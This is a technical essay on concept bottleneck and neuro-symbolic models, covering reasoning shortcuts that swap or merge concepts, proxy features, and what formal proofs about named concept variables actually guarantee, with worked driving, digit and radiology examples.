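The methods for removing leakage limit how much information a concept score carries, but they do not check that the information is about the concept the score is named after. Suppose a driving model has two hard concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and its encoder swaps them, so that "pedestrian" is 1 exactly when there is a red light, and "red light" is 1 exactly when there is a pedestrian. The car should stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and each appears independently in half of the scenes.

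The main leakage measures are all zero. The two scores together carry the same information as the two true concepts, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is 0. Each score carries 0.31 bits about stopping, as much as the true concept it is named after, so its CTL is 0. The scores are as independent of each other as the true concepts are, so ICL is 0. But each score matches the concept it is named after in only half of the scenes, which is chance level. OIS would rise, because the "pedestrian" score predicts red lights perfectly, but it would not distinguish a swap from interconcept leakage.

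Anyone with concept labels would notice the swap immediately. The fault is harder to find in models that learn their concepts without labels.

### Right answers from remapped concepts

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network predicts the concepts and a logical rule written by people computes the answer from them. The training data usually contains only inputs and answers, so the network has to find concepts that make the rule give the right answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

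Their example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". An engineer then reuses the learned concepts in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The model in their example merges the two concepts. Its "red light" variable is 1 if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its "pedestrian" variable is always 0. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) also describes the full swap, in which each variable stands for the other concept. The table compares the two faulty models.

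| Scene | Car, either model | Ambulance, right decision | Ambulance, swapped concepts | Ambulance, merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Drive on (wrong) | Drive on (wrong) |
| Red light only | Stop | Drive on | Stop (wrong) | Drive on |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive on (wrong) |

Both models make the right decision in every ordinary scene, so no test of the car's decisions can distinguish them from a correct model. In the ambulance, the swapped model drives at pedestrians when the light isn't red, and the merged model drives at every pedestrian. A proof that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is 1 would still be valid for both models.

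Swaps and merges also differ in how easily they can be detected and repaired. The merged "red light" score determines whether to stop, so it carries 0.81 bits about the decision, compared with 0.31 for the true concept, and its CTL is 0.62. The whole-list measure is still zero because the two true concepts together determine the decision. A merge can therefore look like leakage when the score is compared with its own true concept, but not when the whole list is compared. An engineer who discovers a swap can repair it by exchanging the names, but renaming can't repair a merge because the model no longer distinguishes the two concepts.

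Concept labels give an ordinary CBM much more protection. But where labels are missing, a CBM is more exposed than a model with a fixed rule, because its label predictor can adapt to whatever the concepts represent. If two concepts had no labels, swapping them together with their weights would leave every prediction unchanged. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues expected CBMs with few concept labels to have reasoning shortcuts too.

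### Counting the shortcuts in a task

The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues gives a formal definition in terms of remappings. Let g be a combination of true concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let α(g) be the combination that the model predicts for it. The rule β turns a combination into an answer. A remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- α changes at least one combination.
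- The network is able to learn an encoder that produces α.
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the training data.

If each remapping always treats the same combination in the same way, the shortcuts can be counted:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

The sum covers every remapping the network can learn. The term in braces is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final subtraction removes the correct reading from the count.

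The driving example has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings. Only the clear road leads to "drive on", so it has to map to itself. Each of the other three can map to any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that fit. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. The training data already includes all four kinds of scene, so more images of them would not remove any of the shortcuts.

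Marconato and colleagues confirmed that models can learn shortcuts even when the training data contains every combination of concepts. They used two tasks: deciding whether three binary values contain an odd number of ones, and adding two handwritten digits. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor until they had 30 nearly optimal models of each kind for each task. Every model learned a shortcut on the first task, and between 83 and 100 percent did on the second, depending on the kind of model.

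Reading each value or digit separately reduced the figure to zero on both tasks. But with two yes-or-no values instead of three, a network that reads each value in the same way can still mistake every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0, because flipping two values never changes whether the number of ones is odd, whereas flipping three always does.

### Four groups of digits

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the problem as a set of constraints and ask whether it has only one solution. In their example, a network has sorted images of the digits 0 to 3 into four groups, A, B, C and D. The groups must be matched to digits using only two constraints, A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. The intended solution is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3.

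If each group must be a different digit, A can be any of the four digits, which fixes D. B can then be either of the two remaining digits, which fixes C. That makes eight solutions, seven of which are shortcuts. Labeling B as 1 also fixes C, but A and D can still be 0 and 3 or 3 and 0, so two solutions remain. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its appendix and a direct count both give two.) A second label, for A or D, leaves only the correct solution.

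One way to look for shortcuts is to swap two labels and check whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that every swap fails if the solution is unique, but show that every swap can also fail when there are several solutions. Suppose three groups must be labeled 0, 1 and 2 so that each label is one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a constraint, but 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 are all solutions, and knowing the label of one group is enough to choose between them.

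For larger problems, they prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver still searched each of eight benchmark tasks in about half a second or less, though it was capped at 10,000 solutions. It reached that cap on the task based on real driving data, which has 21 outputs. Their repair method removed that task's shortcuts only after they fixed the meaning of all 21 outputs by hand, which amounts to labelling everything. This estimate is pessimistic because they used two to eight invented samples for that task, and real data would probably rule out more solutions.

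### Results on real driving data

Marconato and colleagues tested the same problem on Xu and colleagues' dataset. Their model predicted the 21 concepts from dashcam images, then applied traffic rules to choose between four actions. They compared several versions, including Sawada and Nakamura's CBM with unnamed variables. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Actions | Concepts |
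|---|---|---|
| Rules, no concept labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Rules, no concept labels, penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Rules, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Encoder trained only on concept labels, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM with unnamed variables | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. Choosing a model by its driving decisions would therefore select one of the two models with the worst concepts. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels also predicted the same concept combination for every true combination, which is an extreme form of merging. Its concept score varied much more between training runs than the other models' scores did, as we would expect if different runs found different shortcuts.

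These are not strictly reasoning shortcuts, because the definition requires the best possible fit to the answers and an action score of 71 is well short of that. Some of the low concept scores may be ordinary recognition errors. The labels are also imperfect. For left turns, many images have the relevant concepts marked as absent, and adding the labels did not stop the merging.

### Which remedies recover the intended concepts

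Remedies work by ruling out remappings. The table shows the results of the counting formula for the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" when the training data include all four kinds of scene.

| Addition to training | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Reconstructing the image from the concepts, so that two kinds of scene can't share a reading | 5 |
| The ambulance's decisions as a second task | 3 |
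| Labels for "pedestrian" only | 3 |
| Labels for both concepts, but none for scenes with a pedestrian and no red light | 2 |
| Labels for both concepts in every kind of scene | 0 |
| A separate network for each concept, which sees only the people or only the lights | 0 |

Direct labels are the most reliable remedy, but they have to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible encoder can match all the labels and still get an unlabeled combination wrong. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so 21 concepts allow about two million.

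With a second task, a remapping remains possible only if it gives the right answers on both tasks. In the driving example, the ambulance's decisions fix the meaning of "pedestrian" as completely as labels for it would. The three remaining shortcuts concern only whether there is a red light when a pedestrian is present, and neither rule depends on that. In an experiment by Marconato and colleagues, one kind of model learned to add handwritten digits with an F1 score of 99.5 but recognized none of the digits correctly. When it learned to both add and multiply them, its score for recognizing the digits rose to 99.8.

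Training on several tasks helps only if some of them rule out wrong readings that the others allow. The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues mistakenly claims that sums and products together leave only the correct reading of two training examples, one showing 4 and 5 and the other 3 and 2. A model that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20 for the first example. A third task, saying whether the first digit is larger, would rule this out.

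Richer rules can also help. The introduction suggests adding the rule that a light can't be red and green at once. If the model reads green lights correctly, it can then no longer mistake a pedestrian at a green light for a red light. But a flexible encoder could still swap pedestrians and red lights whenever no light is green, so this rule removes only some shortcuts. In some tasks, such as addition, the rules are fixed and there are none to add.

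Reconstruction prevents a model from merging concepts but not from swapping them, because a model that consistently swaps two concepts still has all the information it needs to redraw the image. Redrawing a real street scene from a list of concepts is also very hard.

Separate networks remove every shortcut in the driving example, but only if the training data include all four kinds of scene. Suppose pedestrians in the training data cross only at red lights. The red light already explains every stop, so the pedestrian network can always output 0 and still fit the data. The same problem occurred with handwritten digits when Marconato and colleagues trained models on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Although the models read each digit separately, one kind had an F1 score of 99.3 on the sums but a concept score of 0.2. No single remedy worked reliably across the three kinds of model, but combinations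 of remedies did much better on two of them.

Using separate networks also requires dividing the image into parts first. For street scenes, that takes bounding boxes drawn by people or a detector that already recognizes pedestrians, so the meaning of "pedestrian" comes from outside the model.

If the count of shortcuts is zero, a theorem in the 2026 introduction guarantees that a model which fits the answers as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes that:

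- The true concepts contain everything the image says about the answer, so the concept set is complete.
- Each image determines its concepts with certainty, and each combination of concepts determines one answer.
- When the encoder is divided between two combinations that lead to different answers, the model is less sure of its answer than it could be with a single combination.
- There is unlimited training data.

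The third assumption holds for rules based on probability but not for all versions based on fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth. The first two are more restrictive in practice because concept sets for real tasks are usually incomplete, and a foggy image does not clearly show whether there is an obstacle.

When shortcuts remain, engineers can at least find out which concepts they affect. One method trains several encoders to give the right answers while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible, then averages their predictions. In the driving example, some encoders would mistake pedestrians for red lights and others the reverse, so the average would be uncertain about both but confident about green lights. Annotators could then label only the uncertain concepts. Disagreement is a reliable warning, but the encoders may also agree because they have all learned the same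 mistake.

### Reading a concept from the wrong evidence

Labels fix the value of a concept on the labeled images, but not which image features the encoder uses to predict it. If every pedestrian in the training data stands on a marked crosswalk, an encoder can learn to detect crosswalks and match every label. The counting formula doesn't cover this case, because it counts only remappings among the listed concepts, and "crosswalk" isn't one of them. In their 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues allow images to vary in other ways, such as handwriting style, but assume that this variation is independent of the concepts, which is not true of crosswalks and pedestrians.

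A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a score. Margeloiu and colleagues drew these maps for concepts in the bird data. The map for "leg color" should highlight the leg if the model recognizes the concept as a person does, but it did not. The researchers concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

The majority voting behind the bird labels probably encourages this, because it can give a photograph a leg color label even when the legs are hidden. An encoder that recognizes the species from its head and wings can then predict the leg color correctly without seeing a leg. The score then stands for something like "belongs to a species with black legs".

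Margeloiu and colleagues themselves cautioned that saliency maps can be unreliable. Many maps measure the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, so they can miss evidence that matters. Suppose a score is min(1, a + b), where a is the evidence from the leg, b is the evidence from the plumage, and both equal 1. A small change to either one leaves the score at 1, so the map would highlight neither. Yet the leg alone is enough for a score of 1. A map that doesn't highlight the leg is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not proof that the encoder ignores it.

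A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the concept's score changes. Raman and colleagues did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, using three measures of how much a concept's score depends on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. They found that many concept-based models in practical use fail these tests, partly because the encoders do not always distinguish one concept from another. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map because it shows that irrelevant pixels can change the score.

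But failing a locality test does not always mean that the concept is wrong. A person who sees a shape half hidden behind a parked car also uses the surroundings to judge whether it is a pedestrian. The question is whether the encoder still gets the concept right when the surroundings are misleading. Passing the test doesn't show that the concept is right either, because an encoder can use the right part of the image but respond to the wrong property, such as the length of the leg instead of its color.

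### Why held-out accuracy misses a proxy

A proxy is something that an encoder detects in place of the concept, such as a crosswalk in place of a pedestrian. Held-out images come from the same source as the training images, so the proxy usually predicts the concept in them too. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 held-out images show pedestrians, and a crosswalk is visible in 1,950 of those and in 50 of the others. An encoder that detects only crosswalks is wrong on 100 images, so its concept accuracy is 99 percent. An encoder that detects pedestrians but misses some in poor light might have lower accuracy.

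Now the car drives on country roads without crosswalks, and pedestrians appear in 500 of 10,000 images. The encoder never outputs 1, so it misses all 500. Its accuracy is still 95 percent, because it is right about the other 9,500. A tester has to look at the images with pedestrians separately to see the failure.

A larger held-out set would not help. If two encoders give different outputs on a share δ of the images from some source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most δ:

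|accuracy of encoder 1 − accuracy of encoder 2| ≤ δ

If pedestrians and crosswalks always occurred together in the city, δ would be zero for a crosswalk detector and a perfect pedestrian detector, and no number of city images could distinguish the two detectors. On images from another source, where pedestrians and crosswalks don't occur together, the detectors could disagree on every image.

The bird experiment with changed backgrounds shows this effect in a trained model. When Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the joint CBM's attribute error was roughly double its error on ordinary photographs. Much of that error would not have appeared on held-out photographs with the training backgrounds, because the background would still have matched the species.

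Testers can check for a known proxy by collecting images of crosswalks without pedestrians and pedestrians away from crosswalks. They can also add these images, with labels, to the training data so that detecting crosswalks no longer fits the labels. Both steps require someone to think of crosswalks first, because the concept list and accuracy figures don't show that crosswalks are the proxy.

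## Whether a named variable may be used as a symbol in a proof

Formal proofs about a car start from predicates rather than camera images. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of a situation, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". A CBM seems to supply predicates because it already has variables with names like that. Without such a variable, someone has to build the predicate. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), a phrase like "the robot is near the obstacle" requires an extra classifier or detector, or a feature extractor hand-designed for the task. The paper calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

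McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized AI programs whose parts had misleading names such as "UNDERSTAND". In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, he advises the programmer to call the main loop "G0034" instead, and then try to convince someone that G0034 does what the old name described. The same test works on a CBM. If an engineer renames the variable "obstacle" to "G0034", every proof about the label predictor stays valid, because no step uses the name. The connection between G0034 and obstacles therefore has to be established outside the proof.

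### The inference and its premises

Suppose an engineer proves that the label predictor always outputs "brake" when the variable "obstacle" is true, and concludes that the car brakes for obstacles. The conclusion needs three premises besides the theorem:

- Accuracy: the variable is true when an obstacle is present, with a stated error rate in stated conditions.
- Dependence: the decision depends only on whether each named variable is true or false.
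- Correction: replacing the variable's value with the truth produces the behavior in the theorem.

Accuracy and dependence are enough when nobody intervenes. If the theorem and the dependence premise hold, the car can fail to brake for an obstacle only when the variable is false, so

P(no braking | obstacle) ≤ P(variable false | obstacle)

The right-hand side is the miss rate, the share of obstacles that the encoder misses, so the proof derives a fact about braking from one about perception.

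The correction premise matters when a passenger or a second sensor overwrites the variable. Dependence implies this premise, because the true value is one of the two values the theorem covers. The correction premise does not imply dependence, because a model can respond perfectly when someone corrects "obstacle" and still break the rule when nobody does.

### Four correct cases and a car that does not brake

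Suppose the label predictor brakes if

obstacle − 0.5 × wet > 0.4

This is a new rule, unrelated to the earlier driving examples. Perhaps its designer wanted stronger evidence of an obstacle on wet roads, where braking for a false alarm could cause a skid. With true-or-false values there are four cases:

| Obstacle | Wet road | Obstacle − 0.5 × wet | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Drive on |
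| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Drive on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Brake |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Brake |

The table covers all four combinations of the two yes-or-no variables. The car brakes in both combinations with an obstacle, which proves that "obstacle" implies "brake".

Now the camera records a van on a wet road, and the encoder outputs 0.7 for "obstacle" and 0.8 for "wet road". Both scores are above one half, so a user correctly reads both concepts as true. The label predictor computes 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, and the car does not brake.

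This fault can occur without leakage. Random camera noise, unrelated to whether the car should brake, could make the obstacle score 0.7 instead of 0.95. The dependence premise fails because the decision uses the size of the scores, while the proof covered only 0 and 1.

Correcting the obstacle score would hide the problem. If a passenger sets it to 1, the total becomes 0.6 and the car brakes. The car would brake on any road, because 1 − 0.5 × wet never falls below 0.5. A tester who corrected "obstacle" in a thousand scenes with obstacles would see the car brake every time.

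### Checking every score, or rounding first

A check over the whole range of scores exposes the fault. Because the rule is a weighted sum, its lowest value over a range of scores lies at a corner of that range. If the obstacle score can be anything above 0.5 and the wet-road score anything from 0 to 1, the total can fall almost to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, far below the 0.4 needed for braking. The car drives on whenever the obstacle score is at most 0.4 + 0.5 × wet. That covers 32 percent of the area of score pairs that a user would read as "obstacle". (How often real images land there depends on the encoder.)

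The same calculation shows that an obstacle score above 0.9 always leads to braking, because even on the wettest road the score only has to exceed 0.9. An engineer can keep the model as it is, define the predicate as "the obstacle score is above 0.9", and measure the miss rate at that cut-off instead of at one half. The miss rate will probably be higher, but it is the right one to use in the proof. Alternatively, the engineer can reduce the weight on "wet road" from 0.5 to 0.1, so that every obstacle score above one half leads to braking.

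Rounding the scores before the label predictor receives them also restores dependence. The scores 0.7 and 0.8 both become 1, the total is 0.5, and the car brakes. If the label predictor has no other inputs, only the four cases in the table can then occur.

Rounding does not improve accuracy, however. If the encoder gives a van in fog a score of 0.3, the score rounds to 0 and the car drives on. The theorem is still true, since it covers only cases where the variable is 1. Rounding can even turn a correct decision into a wrong one. With an obstacle score of 0.45 on a dry road, the original model brakes because the score is above the 0.4 threshold, while the rounded model drives on because 0.45 rounds to 0.

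### Objections to each premise, and replies

Findings from earlier sections cast doubt on all three premises. The accuracy premise fails when a variable stands for something else, as with reasoning shortcuts, or when an encoder detects crosswalks instead of pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues explain why designers overlook this. Someone who writes a logic program to add two digits names the predicates and then uses each one as its name suggests. Training does not guarantee that match, and a model may use the ten predicates meant for the left digit to represent the right one. Marconato and colleagues list formal verification among the uses that suffer, because a proof that a car always stops for pedestrians is reliable only to the extent that its "pedestrian" predicate correctly identifies them.

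The best reply is that accuracy can be tested. Engineers also rely on speedometers and brake-pressure sensors that are sometimes wrong, so they measure the error and allow for it. A learned variable can be treated the same way, but its errors are harder to describe. A pressure sensor might drift by a known amount with temperature, whereas an encoder might fail on a kind of image that nobody thought to test.

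Leakage and side channels undermine the dependence premise. A low concept error rate doesn't rule out leakage, because accurate concepts can leak too. In the foggy road example, the model made different decisions for two empty roads with the same true concepts.

A proof can allow the decision to depend on unnamed variables, as long as it covers everything the label predictor receives. Suppose a designer rounds the concepts and adds an unnamed variable s, so that the car brakes if obstacle − 0.5 × wet + s is above 0.4. If s can take any value, the theorem that the car always brakes for an obstacle fails, because the car does not brake for an obstacle on a wet road when s = −0.2. If the designer limits s to zero or above, the theorem holds, and s can still make the car stop for a red light, which the concept list leaves out. However, the engineer can no longer prove that the car drives on when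 there is no obstacle. A model with extra information can therefore provably satisfy some rules, but the designer has to choose which ones and build in the limits.

The correction premise fails when true values overwrite information that the label predictor relied on. Training on corrected concepts, as in the argument for benign leakage, makes corrections safer on average, but it does not establish the premise for every case, as a proof requires.

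When a model passes on logits, a correction inserts a high or low logit instead of 1 or 0, so a proof that checks only 0 and 1 doesn't cover those logits. The engineer knows which two values a correction can insert and can check both.

### Why an average miss rate is not enough

Suppose a car meets 10,000 obstacles, a tenth of them in fog:

| Conditions | Obstacles | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
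| Clear | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Fog | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All driving | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The car misses 1 percent of obstacles overall, but it misses none in clear weather and one in ten in fog. If the misses are independent, a car that meets 20 obstacles in fog has an 88 percent chance of missing at least one. Using the overall rate would underestimate that chance as 18 percent.

If a condition accounts for a share q of the obstacles and the overall miss rate is ε, the miss rate in that condition can be as high as ε/q. A system with an overall miss rate of 1 percent could therefore miss every obstacle in a condition that accounts for 1 percent of them, such as snow at night. The accuracy premise therefore has to include the conditions it applies to.

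Repeated looks at the same obstacle may not help either. A car takes many pictures as it approaches a van, and if each picture had an independent 10 percent chance of a miss, ten misses in a row would almost never happen. But the fog is in every picture, so if the encoder misses the van in one, it is likely to miss it in the next.

Error rates also differ between concepts. *NePTune* (2025) reports F1 scores for three vision-language models at recognizing properties of simple shapes in computer-drawn scenes. Qwen2VL averaged 0.874 over 22 concepts, but it scored 0.980 on "sphere" and 0.604 on whether two objects were the same size. InternVL2.5 had the best average but scored 0.840 on whether two objects had the same color, while a model with a lower average scored 0.982. Someone who needs "same color" in a proof would therefore choose the wrong model by comparing averages.

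### Putting the error into the proof

Some researchers build the perception error into the theorem instead of assuming it away. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, split a perception network's output into two parts:

y = g(x) + v

Here x is the true state of the car, g(x) is the quantity the controller needs (such as the car's position in its lane), and v is the error. Given a limit on v, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car could reach with errors up to that limit. If the set contains no unsafe state, the car is safe as long as the errors stay within the limit.

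The limit comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers record N errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest, and a new error has at least a 90 percent probability of being no larger. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the recorded errors and the new one were equally likely to come in any order, so errors recorded in clear weather give no guarantee for fog.

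It is harder to set error limits that hold for a whole drive than for one moment. The simplest approach divides the allowed risk among the time steps. For 100 steps and a total risk of 5 percent, each step gets 0.05 percent, and a finite limit at that level requires at least 1,999 recorded errors. Limits set at such a low risk are often too wide to prove anything useful.

Geng and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the limit vary with the car's state, because errors also vary with state. For example, camera images blur at high speed, and laser sensors get misleading reflections at certain angles. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, their method gave much tighter sets of reachable states than an existing method whose limits vary only with time. The same idea would apply to the fog example if the car could measure the fog.

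Other approaches use a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes one category for another, or replace the perception system with a simpler model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticizes one method that uses a simpler model because it tested how well that model matched the real perception system but did not formally bound the difference. The accuracy premise therefore remains an assumption, although the rest of the argument is proved.

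### A stop-sign detector inside the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. Writing this rule in terms of pixels would require a description of every possible stop sign, and anyone who had one wouldn't need machine learning to detect the signs. They therefore train a second network g, which they call a specification network, to detect stop signs. The rule for the driving network f becomes:

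if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Their program converts both networks into equations, one group for each neuron, and adds the condition that g outputs "yes" while f does not output "decelerate". A solver then searches for an image that satisfies everything at once. If none exists, the rule holds for every possible image, including ones that nobody has ever taken. (Their Theorem 1 mistakenly has "satisfiable" where the argument needs "unsatisfiable".)

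The experiments used simpler tasks than driving. One rule required f to assign an image to a class whenever a detector for that class outputs 1. f satisfied this rule for all ten classes in all five repetitions on German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The solver found a counterexample on handwritten digits in every case but one, where it ran out of time. Two other rules failed on both datasets. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the rules, and they suspect that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs.

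The rule also holds automatically if the detector never outputs 1, and their result cannot rule out this explanation. Each traffic-sign detector had only three layers of five neurons, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many signs the detectors found.

The theorem relates two networks, and only the detector g connects it to real signs. If snow covers a stop sign and g outputs "no", the car satisfies the rule whether or not it slows down. When the rule holds, f can ignore at most the share of signs that g misses. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the detector, rather than the actual label, decides the class. They recommend training the detector on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, to avoid systematic errors that both networks share.

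The proof does not assume dependence, because f processes the image itself and the theorem covers every image. Correction is not relevant either, because overwriting the detector's output would not change anything in the car.

Proofs about every possible image often fail on random noise that no camera would produce, so Xie and colleagues also add a network trained to reconstruct normal images. They ignore any image that it reconstructs badly. The remaining counterexamples looked much more like real digits. But the test for normal images is then another learned predicate, so the proof also needs a premise about that predicate's accuracy.

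*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) verifies systems in which a network extracts symbols and a probabilistic reasoner uses them, and tests the method on a real driving dataset. It proves robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the answer. This protects against noise, but a model that consistently swaps the symbols for pedestrians and red lights can also be robust, so the proof does not show that the symbols match their names.

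### Comparing concepts through CLIP

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) get their predicates from CLIP instead of training a detector for each. Their specification language, Conspec, compares the strength of two concepts. For example, an engineer can write that if a classifier outputs "truck", "wheels" must be stronger than "ears" in the image. They tested it on a ten-class image classifier, using a dataset whose images people had labeled with 18 attributes.

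1. They average CLIP's embeddings of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get one vector q for each concept.
2. They fit a linear map, z = Mw + d, that turns the classifier's internal features w into an approximate CLIP embedding z.
3. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between z and q, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.
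4. A solver searches for features w that make the classifier output "truck" while "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels".

The search is fast because the length of z cancels out when comparing two concepts, leaving a linear condition:

z·q₁/‖q₁‖ > z·q₂/‖q₂‖

The classifier's last layer is linear too, so the solver took at most a few seconds per rule. The proof does not involve the rest of the network, which computes w from the image.

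Since no one knows how to describe the set of all realistic images mathematically, Mangal and colleagues searched for violations within boxes. For each of the 512 features, a box spans the lowest to the highest value among a group of real images. They found violations in a single box covering all the images that the classifier called trucks. Using only the correctly classified trucks reduced the violations, and splitting the trucks into 11 smaller boxes reduced them further. They report no violations in two of the 11 truck boxes and one of the ten car boxes, but each of those boxes contained a single point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the violations to noise, since a box also contains combinations of feature values that no image produces.

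A box can also be too small. Suppose a box spans the range of each feature across 2,000 truck images. A new truck image has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the range of any one feature. If there are 512 features and they vary independently, about 40 percent of new truck images would fall outside the box, and no proof about the box would apply to them. Correlations between the features would probably lower this figure.

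The interpretation of the concepts is the larger assumption. Mangal and colleagues write that their verification is "sound only with respect to the interpretation" of the predicates, and they support that interpretation with statistics. The map from the classifier to CLIP accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings (R² = 0.786). They also used attributes found in more than 70 percent of a class's images to list 522 comparisons they expected to hold, and checked how often each held on test images. Most of the comparisons for trucks and cars held consistently, except some involving the concept "text".

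This test checks "wheels" on images of trucks as a group, so a vector that responded to trucks in general would also pass, just as a bird model can predict leg color from the species without using the legs. To rule this out, testers would have to compare trucks with hidden wheels to trucks with visible ones, which this dataset's labels for individual images would allow.

Even with a perfect map, a concept could be stronger than another without being present. A photograph of a ship has neither wheels nor ears, but its embedding has some similarity to both words, so one of them will be stronger. A proof that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" therefore does not prove that the image contains wheels.

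A later study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), uses closely related concept predicates but replaces formal verification with statistical analysis to locate faults and monitor a model while it runs. Statistical analysis does not provide a guarantee for every point in a box, but that may be a small loss for predicates whose meaning already rests on statistics.

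### Checking a radiology report with a solver

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies logic to chest X-ray reports written by vision-language models. Each report has a findings section, which describes what is visible, and an impression section, which gives diagnoses. The findings play a role similar to that of the concepts in a CBM.

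A language model converts the findings into a list with a one or a zero for each possible finding. Another language model drafted medical rules, which clinicians checked and revised. One rule might be that a blunted costophrenic angle (the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs) implies a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then receives the findings, the rules and the negation of a diagnosis. If they cannot all be true, the findings entail the diagnosis. If they can, the diagnosis lacks support, and the system can remove it from the report.

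The proof relates one part of a text to another. If the model wrongly reports a blunted angle, Z3 will confirm the effusion. If the model overlooks the blunted angle, the finding gets a 0, and a report with no effusion passes the check. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes correct findings, a faithful translation into logic and correct rules, and they leave it to the radiologist to check the findings.

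Formal verification experts checked 100 of the translations and found no errors, which is encouraging, but a true error rate of 3 percent would still produce that result about one time in 20. The translation also records a finding as absent if the report mentions it only vaguely or not at all. Clinicians often treat omitted findings as absent too, but a vague mention may indicate doubt, and the translation discards that doubt just as rounding does in a CBM.

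The filter enforces part of the dependence premise. A vision-language model may take a diagnosis directly from the image, as a side channel would, but the filter removes any diagnosis that the findings don't entail. It doesn't add entailed diagnoses that the model left out.

On two datasets with known diagnoses, filtering raised the precision of seven models by 0.2 to 18 percentage points but lowered their recall, the share of true diagnoses they reported, by 1 to 9 points. Singh and colleagues describe the trade-off as clinically advantageous because it avoids unnecessary procedures. But filtering also removed some correct diagnoses, and a patient whose disease was missed would not benefit from the report being consistent.

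The paper defines soundness as the share of diagnoses that the findings entail, so a filter that keeps only entailed diagnoses should score exactly 1. But the filtered reports scored between 0.93 and 0.98, below the researchers' target of 0.99 for safety-critical use. Soundness may be defined differently for the labeled datasets, perhaps as agreement with the known diagnoses, but the paper does not give a second definition.

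The table compares the three systems.

| System | What the proof covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Every possible image of a given size: if the detector outputs "yes", the other network gives the required output | The detector recognizes the real sign |
| Mangal and colleagues | Every set of features in a box: if the classifier outputs "truck", "wheels" is stronger than "ears" | Similarity to the caption vectors reflects wheels and ears, and real images fall inside the box |
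| Singh and colleagues | One report: the findings and the rules entail the diagnosis | The findings match the X-ray, and the translation and the rules are correct |

### Theorems about numbers and claims about obstacles

All three proofs are about mathematical objects: networks, vectors and lists of zeros and ones. The corrected braking rule is another example. For all scores between 0 and 1,

if o > 0.9, then o − 0.5w > 0.4

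This is a theorem about numbers, so no observation can refute it. "The car brakes for obstacles" is a claim about the world, and a dirty camera lens could make it false tomorrow.

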